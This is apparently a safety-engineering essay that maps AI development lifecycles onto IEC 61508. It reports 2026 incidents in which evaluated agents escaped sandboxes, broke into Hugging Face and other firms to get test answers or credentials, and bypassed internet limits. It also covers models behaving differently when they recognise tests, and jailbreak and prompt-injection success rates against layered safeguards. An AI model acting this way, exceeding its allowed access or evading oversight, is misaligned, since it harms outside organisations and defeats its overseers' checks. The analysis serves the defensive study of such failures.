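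During an experimental reinforcement-learning run, the rate of such evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. There was also evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, as models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't.

The rise matters because it can make the model seem to have improved even if its behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of the situations it treats as real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, the rate the developer measures falls from 9.8% to 7.9%, a drop of about a fifth.

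The figures come from one run and count only awareness that appears in the written reasoning. A model might recognise a test without saying so, or mention a test without acting on it. The figures also don't show which part of the training caused the rise. But they are a good reason to compare checkpoints, because a developer who measured awareness only in the finished model would see 20.6% and could not tell that it had grown tenfold.

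### The case for keeping one stage

ISO/IEC 5338 covers heuristic systems as well as machine learning. A hand-written set of rules has no pretraining, and neither does a small spam filter trained in a single run. A compulsory pretraining stage would benefit a few very large projects, but thousands of ordinary ones would have to explain why they had left it out.

Standards are also slow to change. The amendments on generative AI went to a vote in August 2025 and may come out in March 2027. If their drafters had fixed a sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and one round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's use of specialist models and distillation would already have been awkward to describe. Companies even draw the line between pretraining and mid-training in different places.

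Another argument is that the developer should focus its testing on the finished model, because only that model reaches users. Tests of a freshly pretrained model are also hard to interpret. The model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering, so a low score might be weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested. To get a useful result, the developer would have to post-train a copy first.

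ISO/IEC 5338 lets its users choose their lifecycle, so a frontier developer can already divide the build stage and set entry and exit criteria for each part.

### The case for splitting it

This last argument is weaker than it seems, because the added checks are optional. A customer who reads that a developer conforms to ISO/IEC 5338 can't tell whether the developer added them.

The standard treats a stage as a group of activities with a place in an order, which also supports separating the three. Post-training has to follow pretraining, and a customer's fine-tuning usually follows both.

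The steps also need different requirements. Before pretraining, the developer decides which knowledge to filter out of the data, and this decision is expensive to reverse. In post-training, it decides which requests the model should refuse and how the model should behave when it uses tools. It can revise these post-training decisions in days or weeks. A single list of requirements for "the model" makes it easy to put off the pretraining requirements until it is too late.

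If a developer tests only the finished model and it fails, the developer has to find out which step caused the fault. With test results from each checkpoint, the developer can go back to the last good one, which may avoid an expensive rerun. Some intermediate models also reach people, because developers publish pretrained weights, use checkpoints internally and build other products from them.

The argument that a standard should be neutral about techniques is a strong objection to listing today's techniques, but a weak objection to defining stages by events. An AI standard could follow the realisation phase of IEC 61508, which contains smaller lifecycles for hardware and software, by keeping one build stage and requiring a smaller lifecycle inside it for general-purpose models. A new inner stage would begin whenever the developer substantially changes the training objective or the kind of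 data, or when somebody else takes over the weights. A spam filter trained once would have only one inner stage, while DeepSeek's specialist models would each have their own.

Fine-tuning by a customer is easier to place in the lifecycle because it resembles modification, phase 15 of IEC 61508, more than building. The customer is changing a product that somebody has already tested, so the rule for modifications should apply, which is to check the effects of a change before making it. The OECD's "build and/or adapt" phase does not distinguish modification from building.

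### What each stage would need

The table gives one possible set of inputs, outputs and checks.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including mid-training | Threat scenarios, decisions on what to filter out, a forecast of the model's skills | Pretrained checkpoint, record of the data, measured skills compared with the forecast | Test dangerous capabilities on a briefly post-trained copy; update the scenarios if a skill is stronger than expected |
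| Post-training | Approved checkpoint, written rules for behaviour, reviewed examples, tasks and scoring methods | Candidate model, record of each training run, saved checkpoints | Repeat the same safety tests at each checkpoint; look for cheating on tasks; measure evaluation awareness |
| Distillation | Approved teacher model, smaller starting model | New model, record of both parents | Test the new model separately, because it may have lost safeguards that its teacher had |
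| Fine-tuning by a customer | Released model, developer's list of assumptions, customer's data and purpose | Changed model, record of the differences | Repeat the developer's safety tests and the customer's own, including some unrelated to the new data |

The last check in the table follows directly from the work of Betley and colleagues. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write code will naturally test its code, but their results show that the fault may appear in its answers on other subjects. To look for such faults, the customer would need the developer's tests, which few developers now supply in full.

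Each check also needs a pass mark, which the developer should write down before the training run begins. Otherwise the developer will choose the mark after spending millions on a model it wants to keep. Someone must also have the authority to stop the next run. IEC 61508 would require independence too, so that the team that produced the candidate model through reinforcement learning isn't the only one to judge it.

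A large training run can produce hundreds of saved checkpoints, so running the full set of tests on each would be wasteful. A developer could instead run a small set often and the full set at each stage boundary. The small set should stay the same throughout, because changing the questions would make a rise such as the one from 2% to 20.6% impossible to see. It should also include tasks with tools, because the fault in Anthropic's experiment persisted in those tasks.

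A model can also change after training. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text notes, under "transition", that people may deploy a model in a different format from the one they developed. For example, developers often store the weights with less numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. This alters the weights without further training, so the final tests should use the version that customers will get.

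## Can a model cause harm before its operation stage begins?

A model can cause harm before its operation stage begins. In 2026, models still in training or under evaluation got into the systems of companies that had no part in the work. A developer who followed one of the AI lifecycle models might not have been watching for this, because those lifecycles put monitoring after deployment.

### Where monitoring begins

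"Operate and monitor" is the sixth of the OECD's seven phases, and NIST and ISO/IEC 22989 have a very similar stage at almost the same point. In ISO/IEC 5338, continuous validation tests a model after deployment. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises suppliers to talk to their customers about monitoring and intervention "during the operation". Incident handling would most naturally belong to operation or maintenance.

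None of these documents states that a model is harmless before release, and all of them allow for managing risk during development. For most systems, though, the main risk then is that the project fails. A half-trained spam filter, for example, sorts saved messages, so at worst its mistakes spoil a test result.

A model that can act through software tools can cause harm before its operation stage begins. If it can run commands on a connected computer, it can do as much damage in a test as after release.

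A developer could start continuous validation early, since ISO/IEC 5338 lets stages overlap, but that process checks for drift and loss of performance. An agent (a model that works through a task with tools) that steals the answers to its test will score higher, so a performance check would record an improvement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, which it describes as isolated virtual computers, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

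According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

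Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face and began containment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

It is unclear which stage that model was in. OpenAI first called it "pre-release", according to Axios, but the August report describes a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. If the report is right, the model had no deployment stage ahead of it, and a developer who waited for deployment before monitoring it would never have monitored it. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a commercial product, so the same model can be in operation for customers and under test inside the company, with fewer safeguards in the test.

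OpenAI found that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. Those safeguards were off during evaluation, so protection was weakest before release. Evaluators have good reason to switch them off, because they want to know what the model itself can do, but preventing harm then depends much more on the sandbox.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been warnings. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet because its task depended on files it couldn't open. By 26 May, agents had succeeded in reaching it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

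Training had also contributed to the damage at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. In one of the runs that produced the prototype, the model sometimes earned a reward after probing systems outside its task, and it probed more often as the run continued.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incident happened in April.

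The tests ran on machines set up by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models had their safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products.

| Model under evaluation | Consequence | What the model did when the target looked real |
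|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | It continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company | It decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | It broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

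Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

These incidents harmed people who had no connection to the test. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This fairly describes most of what happened, because the models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised that a system was real and carried on.

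The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes these events in an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. It attributes the unauthorised access directly to malfunctioning AI systems. That malfunction happened during testing, which is two phases before "operate and monitor" in the OECD's lifecycle.

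In a test described by OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute told the agents which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

### A training run in September

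The third case happened earlier in a model's life than the other two. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run was looking for information about the writer of a blog post. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot and sent it questions, most of which contained clues from the task.

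The known consequences were slight. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned that model and paused most work on its most capable ones.

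OpenAI had written a safety case for its training. Safety cases usually concern release, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them by whether a system is acceptably safe to *deploy*. OpenAI's case rested on two assumptions. It wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but correctly assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

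The alarm worked but the stop didn't, so a safety engineer would count this as a failed safety function, just as if the press camera had detected the hand but the brake had not closed.

### Internal use before release

Between testing and release, developers often let their own staff use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. None of the four AI lifecycle models names internal deployment as a stage.

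A defender of those lifecycle models could reply that internal use is deployment to a small group. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts releasing a system to certain users, or applying it to certain real tasks, as deployment. The OECD's phrase "make available for use" could also cover use by employees.

Counting internal use and public release as one deployment stage is a problem because they have different hazards. A customer's chatbot can't normally edit the developer's code or connect to its research computers, but a coding agent used by the developer's engineers may need to do both. With a single stage, the developer could easily save its most careful checks for the public release and do less before internal use.

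OpenAI found misaligned actions in its internal use of a model built for long tasks. Before redeploying the model, it replayed a small set of those cases with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model, without a good reason, connected to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to connect to colleagues' machines.

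OpenAI's written rules only partly covered this stage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk came from a model getting around oversight. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools.

A lifecycle for frontier models should name internal use as a stage of its own, with its own entry check.

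### Does IEC 61508 do better?

IEC 61508 does somewhat better, because its hazard analysis isn't limited to normal operation. Engineers are used to the idea that a plant can kill someone before it starts production. For the heated vessel, the analysis would include its first heating, during commissioning.

IEC 61508 is much less useful for software still in development, because its detailed rules for writing and testing code are meant to keep faults out of the finished system. The code can't cause physical harm until someone connects it to equipment. For example, faulty cut-off software for a heated vessel can run on an office computer for a year without overheating anything.

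IEC 61508 likewise treats a faulty development tool as a concern because it could introduce a fault into the product, not because it might injure people while a programmer is using it. A company that applied the standard only to its finished AI product would probably treat the training run as part of realisation and never assess what the half-trained model could do.

### The test environment as equipment under control

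The company could apply the standard a second time, to the place where it trains and tests models. The equipment under control would be the agents together with the computers, networks and shared services they run on. This equipment is in operation from the first day of training, so its safety lifecycle needs to start before then.

Developers have moved towards the view that a model can cause harm before its operation stage begins. Anthropic concludes that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

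For tests of hacking ability, the first five phases could contain the following.

| Phase | What the developer would write down |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept | The model's known skills and habits, its tools, how many copies run at once, the program that starts and stops them, and everything the computers are connected to |
| 2. Overall scope definition | A boundary that takes in test partners, shared internal services and outside organisations, and covers training runs with tools as well as formal tests; misuse by customers is left to another analysis |
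| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | Events such as an agent entering an outside company's system, publishing harmful software or taking over the developer's own computers, with the causes of each |
| 4. Overall safety requirements | Functions such as "no agent acts on a system outside the approved list" and "a run stops before an escape can harm anyone", each with a target |
| 5. Overall safety requirements allocation | Which functions go to network isolation, monitoring, automatic shutdown, staff and the design of the tasks |

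In phase 3, an analyst who assumes no protection has to consider an agent with an open internet connection and instructions to break into something, which is what Anthropic had by accident. Starting from that assumption would have given an analyst a strong reason to check the connection before the first run.

The list of causes would include the tasks. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Removing impossible tasks and checking invented names would reduce the hazard at its source but wouldn't eliminate it, because evaluators can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

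Phase 4 requires numbers, and Anthropic's review gives a rough starting point. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. For a programme of that size to have only about a 10% chance of a single bad run, the rate would have to be below one in 1.4 million. The runs differed a great deal, so the average is only a guide to the scale of the problem.

The stopping time matters as much as the rate. When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring, the first alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a stop within a few hours would have been soon enough. The package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems in the roughly one hour it was online, so a stop that took as long as the one in September would have come too late.

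Allocation in phase 5 would give each part of that function an owner, so somebody would have to be responsible for the automatic stop as well as the alarm, and test the two together.

One difficulty with borrowing the standard this way is that a stolen password barely counts as harm under ISO/IEC Guide 51, so the developer would have to widen the definition.

A deeper problem is that the developer runs the test to find out how capable the model is, but needs to know this already to build a strong enough sandbox. The developer can partly solve this by assuming that the new model is considerably more capable than the last one, and by first testing earlier checkpoints in stricter isolation.

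The failure rates are also less stable than those of a pressure vessel, because an agent that can't solve its task may keep looking for another way, including a weak point in the sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape it, which resembles the regular test of a vessel's cut-off. But a sandbox that has held against this year's models may not hold against the next model.

Each new model should therefore count as a modification of the test environment, even if the computers are unchanged. An unexpected discovery should count as one too. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI found evidence that someone or something had taken control of an internal software service at administrator level. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Under IEC 61508, the evidence found on 5 July would have been a good reason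 to return to the hazard analysis before restarting the evaluations.

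## Who carries which safety requirement: the model, its safeguards or the outside world?

In phase 5 of IEC 61508, called allocation, engineers decide which protections will reduce each risk and by how much. For a pressure vessel, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. A frontier developer also relies on several protections, some run by other organisations, but has no agreed way to state how much each must reduce the risk.

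### The arithmetic for a pressure vessel

Suppose the hazard analysis of the heated vessel finds that the pressure would rise dangerously 0.2 times a year (once in five years), and that each rise would burst an unprotected vessel. The company will tolerate at most 0.00001 bursts a year (one in 100,000 years). The offshore oil and gas industry typically applies a limit of that size to individual hazardous events, according to *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

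The protections therefore have to make a burst 20,000 times rarer (0.2 divided by 0.00001). Engineers call this number the risk reduction factor.

The relief valve supplies part of the required risk reduction. For a first estimate, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives a relief valve a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, assuming sound design, inspection and maintenance. The valve therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 100. The electronic heater cut-off must supply the remaining factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act.

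Engineers look this figure up in the standard to find the SIL. The table below combines IEC's two sets of limits with the risk reduction factors in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

| SIL | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure each time | Risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: one dangerous failure per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |
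| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |

"Low demand" means the function has to act less than once a year on average. The cut-off is a low-demand function, and 1 in 200 is in the SIL 2 band. The hourly limits apply to functions that act more often, such as the press camera, or continuously.

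The relief valve gets no SIL, though Fowler expects that some transport applications would need an equivalent for such measures.

The result depends heavily on how much risk reduction the valve is credited with. In a similar example with a tank, Lundteigen gives the relief valve a risk reduction factor of only 10. With that figure, the vessel's cut-off could fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 3. The target that the electronics designers must meet therefore depends on someone else's judgement about the valve.

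### When one fault defeats both protections

The calculation multiplies 0.2 by 1/200 and 1/100, which is correct only if the two protections fail independently. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, calls independence a fundamental assumption of this kind of analysis. Common-cause failures violate this assumption because one cause makes several protections fail at about the same time.

For example, the pressure sensor and the relief valve might connect to the vessel through the same short pipe. If residue from the liquid blocks the pipe, the sensor keeps reading the old pressure and the valve never feels the rise. Suppose one in ten failures of the cut-off has a cause like this:

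- The cut-off fails when needed 0.001 times a year (0.2 × 1/200).
- In a tenth of these cases the valve is blocked too, which gives 0.0001 bursts a year.
- In the other nine tenths the valve still fails 1 time in 100, which adds 0.000009.

The total is 0.000109 bursts a year, about eleven times the target. A better valve would hardly help, because the shared blockage causes more than 90% of the bursts. A better cut-off would help, but to meet the target it could fail only about once in 2,200 demands, which is SIL 3. A second pipe would probably be cheaper.

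Even if only one in a hundred cut-off failures also disabled the valve, the burst rate would be twice the target.

Part 6 of the standard, IEC (2010), includes a method for estimating the effect of shared hardware faults. The risk that someone deliberately causes both failures is harder to quantify. An intruder who can change the vessel's temperature setting over the network might also be able to raise the pressure at which the cut-off acts.

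Fowler adds that engineers often can't demonstrate independence during allocation, because nobody has chosen the technology yet. In that case, every electronic function that protects against the same hazard should get the highest SIL in the group, and the engineers should confirm the result during realisation.

### Three layers around a frontier model

If the hazardous event is someone using a model to carry out a severe attack, such as a large cyberattack, the protections form three layers.

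| Layer | Examples | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model refuses dangerous requests, or lacks the knowledge to answer them | The developer |
| System-level safeguards | Classifiers, monitoring, limits on who gets access and how often | The developer, or a company that hosts the model |
| External measures | Customer checks, screening of DNA-synthesis orders, software patching | Customers, DNA suppliers, software makers and others |

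Trained behaviour is an awkward first layer of protection because the model is also the source of the hazard. Its closest counterpart is the vessel's ordinary temperature controller. Lundteigen describes layers of protection analysis, a common method for allocating risk reduction. Under this method, an ordinary control system can count as reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, and only when it didn't cause the event. A cautious developer could apply the same limit to the model's refusals.

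Some external measures reduce the harm instead of preventing the event. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) observes that an airbag does not meet this definition, since the car is just as wrecked either way, and suggests treating it as an "honorary safety function". Similarly, backups of a company's data don't stop a cyberattack, but they make it much less damaging.

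Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year seriously try to misuse a model. Training fails to stop 1 request in 10, the safeguards miss 1 in 20 of those, and external measures fail to stop 1 in 50 of the people who get an answer. A developer who treats these layers as if they were the valve and the cut-off would multiply 1,000 by the three failure rates and get 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years.

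| Assumption | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Each person tries once, and the layers are independent | 0.1 |
| Each person tries once, but half the requests that get past the model also fool the safeguards | 1 |
| Each person tries 100 times, and the layers are independent | About 8 |
| The same, but monitoring closes each account after 5 tries | About 0.5 |
| Someone publishes a technique that defeats both the model and the safeguards | 20 |

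The second row is a common-cause failure. A request disguised as schoolwork may get past both the model and the classifier for the same reason, especially if the developer built the classifier from a similar model or trained both on similar examples.

The third row has no counterpart for the pressure vessel, because nobody is varying their attempts to get past its safeguards. If the layers are independent, a single request has a 1 in 200 chance of getting through, and a person who makes 100 different attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

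Monitoring helps in the fourth row because it reduces the number of attempts, even though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. This works only if a banned user can't easily open another account.

In the last row, the first two layers provide no protection, so safety depends entirely on the external measures. The published technique is like a programming mistake present in every copy of a safety system, except that people are actively looking for it.

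### What developers have measured

Most published measurements come from developers testing their own safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers against about 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a risk reduction factor of about 20. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

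Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and four got through all eight levels of the challenge. Because an attacker needs only one attempt to work, a safeguard that let through an average of 4.4% of prepared attempts still didn't stop the most successful participants.

A newer version has a much lower failure rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which people spent 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk weakness. This rate isn't comparable with IEC's limit of 1 in 100,000 for a low-demand safety system, although it is lower, because a person who finds a weakness can reuse it and tell others. Later attempts may then succeed every time until the developer fixes it.

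Measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard avoids part of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse (one that works across many harmful requests) in the earlier model, and more than 7 hours in the later one. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

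In November 2025 Anthropic also reported how well Claude Opus 4.5 resisted repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some targets evidently resist nearly every attempt, so assuming independence overestimated the risk in this case. Developers should measure attack success over many attempts instead of calculating it from one.

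There is less evidence on the outer layer. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. After an update, the software flagged about 97% of the AI-redesigned sequences most likely to keep a harmful function, a reduction factor of about 33. This reduction applies only to orders screened with such software.

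This 33 and the classifiers' 20 cannot be multiplied into a combined factor of 660, because the first is based on DNA sequences and the second on requests to a chatbot. To measure the layers' combined effect, somebody would have to follow the same simulated attackers through both and record how many succeed.

### Why the AI lifecycle models can't record the division

The short allocation record for the vessel lists the hazardous event, the total reduction of 20,000, the shares of 100 and 200, and the assumption that the two protections are independent. An engineer who later wants to remove the relief valve can see from this record that the cut-off would then have to be 100 times better.

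None of the AI lifecycle models requires such a record, and the OECD's phases and the stages in ISO/IEC 22989 have no allocation step. The architecture process in ISO/IEC 5338 covers a DNA supplier no better than it covers the fence around the press. An annex to TR 5469 maps ISO/IEC 5338 to IEC 61508, so a company can look up which processes correspond. The company would still have to supply the risk reduction figures itself, because ISO/IEC 5338 has no total risk reduction to divide among the model, its safeguards and the outside world.

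A developer following NIST's framework could list all three layers when deciding how to treat a risk, but the list might not show how much the developer relies on classifiers or refusals.

Not having an allocation causes trouble when something changes. Suppose a developer loosens its classifier because customers complain about refused requests. Its staff can see that harmless refusals have fallen, but they can't tell whether the remaining layers of protection are still sufficient. The developer may also never have recorded that it relies on DNA suppliers to screen their orders, so nobody checks whether they still do.

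Unlike the vessel's record, a useful record for a frontier model would need to include the number of attempts the developer assumes each attacker can make. In the invented example, raising that number from 5 to 100 makes successful attacks about sixteen times more frequent.

### When the weights are released

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the safeguards around it. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account limits. A company that hosts the model can add its own safeguards, but an attacker doesn't have to use that company.

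The first layer becomes much weaker too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that cheap fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, even without access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data has a more lasting effect, but an attacker with good data and enough time could restore the missing knowledge.

If both inner layers fail completely, the invented example gives 20 successful attacks a year instead of 0.1. To get back to 0.1, the external measures would have to stop all but 1 attacker in 10,000, instead of all but 1 in 50. No DNA supplier or software company has agreed to make its measures 200 times more effective when someone else publishes a model, and most won't know that anyone is relying on them.

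A developer who plans to release the weights has to allocate safety requirements before pretraining, because filtering the pretraining data is the one protection that stays with the model and is hard to remove. The decision is also permanent, since the developer can't recall the copies, whereas the maker of a faulty relief valve can at least ask customers to send it back.

Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as their release. Both inner layers, the model and its safeguards, therefore depend on the security of the developer's computers, and a successful theft causes a common-cause failure of the two. A developer that publishes impressive figures for its classifiers should also say how much it relies on keeping the weights secret.

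### How duties pass from developer to deployer

Lundteigen says that in the process industry, the facility's owner is responsible for the whole lifecycle, even when it hires a contractor for phases 1 to 12.

A company that builds a product on a frontier model is in a similar position for that product's ordinary hazards. For example, a hospital and its software supplier can use the assumptions stated in the model developer's manual to decide how many urgent letters the model may miss and how many the nurses must catch. There is no owner for severe misuse, because the harm may happen far from any of the companies involved.

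Even a safeguard that the developer runs may depend on the deployer. Suppose a company offers a chemistry tutor to 10,000 students and sends all their questions to the developer through one account. The developer can't cut off a suspicious user after five attempts without shutting down the tutor for everyone. The company has to mark each request with a code for the individual user, or count the attempts itself. If it does neither, no one enforces the five-attempt limit that the developer used in its calculation.

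They also need to agree on what happens when a layer is out of service. Lundteigen lists, among the basic duties in operation, having another measure in place and monitoring it while a safety function is temporarily unavailable. If a developer's classifier stops working for an hour, the developer could block the riskiest subjects or suspend some customers' access during that time. If the developer lets all requests through instead, it removes the second layer without telling the people who rely on it.

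Safety requirements are hardest to assign to external organisations. A developer can write a requirement into a customer's contract, but it usually has no contract with a DNA supplier. It can assume that suppliers screen their orders, check how many do, and claim less risk reduction from screening if fewer do than it assumed. Only a government can make screening compulsory, so part of the allocation depends on public policy.

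### Should developers set numerical targets?

The best argument for targets is that they show when protections are insufficient. A developer can always say that it has added "multiple layers of protection", but a target also requires it to state what each layer must achieve, which someone else can test. Rough numbers are enough to show that the number of attempts, or a weakness shared by the model and its classifier, matters more than another small improvement in the classifier.

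A developer doesn't need to estimate how many attacks would occur without any protection, which would be very hard. Fowler notes that IEC 61508 also allows engineers to start from the highest tolerable rate of the hazardous event, as long as they know its consequences.

IEC 61508 also offers a precedent for applying targets to a technology that engineers didn't trust. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, Lundteigen recalls, engineers objected that software was less transparent than relays, that its faults could stay hidden for a long time and that no accepted best practice existed for safety-critical software. The standard, published in 1998, responded to these objections by combining failure targets with strict requirements for how engineers work. People make much the same objections to trained models today.

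The first objection concerns the word "tolerable". Ladkin complains that IEC 61508 doesn't say who must accept a risk or how to find out what society accepts. Companies can follow decades of practice for a vessel, but no comparable figure for tolerable risk exists for an attack that could kill thousands of people, and a developer shouldn't choose one alone.

The measurements are also less reliable than those for hardware. Lundteigen warns that even for ordinary safety systems, the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data and assumptions. A classifier's failure rate also depends on who is attacking it and what they have learned. The first edition of IEC 61508 Part 1 excluded precautions against unauthorised people from its scope. Engineers now have to consider malicious acts, but the standard's failure limits still suit equipment failures better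 than deliberate attacks.

SILs fit the safeguards of frontier models badly. Suppose a popular model receives 1,000 seriously harmful requests a day. IEC 61508 sets hourly failure limits for functions needed more than once a year, so those limits would apply. To reach even SIL 1, the safeguards could fail at most once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 4.2 million requests. Ladkin cites a related criticism by the software engineer Martyn Thomas, that a function that may fail once in 10,000 hours can be critical and difficult to build but gets no SIL, so the standard gives no guidance on how to develop it. Most safeguards for frontier models are probably in this position.

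Setting a separate target for each event can also hide a transfer of risk from one event to another. Ladkin gives the example of an experimental jet fuel that burned less fiercely after a crash but would have needed new fuel systems, which might have made engines more likely to fail in flight. IEC 61508 sets limits for each hazardous event but gives no guidance on comparing the risk of fire with the risk of engine failure. Similarly, an AI developer's stricter classifier for hacking requests would stop some attackers, but it would also refuse some of the people who find and repair security flaws. If software makers then patch more slowly, the developer has strengthened its own safeguard at the expense of an external one.

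On balance, developers should set numerical targets for what they can test, such as the share of a fixed set of attacks that succeeds after 100 attempts, the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, the time taken to close an abusive account, and the share of relevant suppliers that screen their orders. They should publish these targets with the assumptions that link the layers. No one can currently support a single probability of catastrophe or a SIL for a chatbot.

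## Can a repeating lifecycle satisfy a sequential one?

Frontier developers change their models often, and a failure rate measured for a safeguard applies to the version they tested. Engineers can repeat phases under IEC 61508, just as developers can repeat the stages of an AI lifecycle, although IEC 61508 looks like a single pass from concept to disposal. The main difference is that IEC 61508 requires engineers to work out which earlier results are still valid after a change, while the AI documents leave this largely to the developer.

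### Both kinds of lifecycle can repeat

The OECD's phases often repeat and need not run in sequence, and the stages in ISO/IEC 5338 can repeat, overlap and run backwards. The Bureau of Indian Standards text contrasts AI systems, whose requirements a team can refine after each prototype, with traditional software, which has "fixed, well-defined requirements".

A company can also use a different lifecycle under IEC 61508, as long as it meets all the same objectives and requirements. The first edition of Part 1 (IEC, 1997) requires the company to specify that lifecycle during safety planning. These rules do not forbid a repeating lifecycle.

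IEC 61508 even requires some repetition. If a later decision could undermine an earlier one, engineers must do a further hazard and risk analysis. IEC gives the example of a safety valve whose first analysis covers failing open and failing closed. When engineers later examine the detailed design of the control system, they find that the valve could also oscillate, which creates a new route to an accident. A frontier developer who finds halfway through training that a model has an unexpected skill is in much the same position.

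One point in the order is fixed, because at least one functional safety assessment must take place before the hazards are present. Assessors can otherwise carry out assessments after each phase or after several. For the heated vessel, the deadline is before anyone heats it, and for a model that can act through tools, it is before the first training run with those tools. A developer that repeats every stage many times but has its first independent assessment just before release would miss that deadline.

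### What a company must redo after a change

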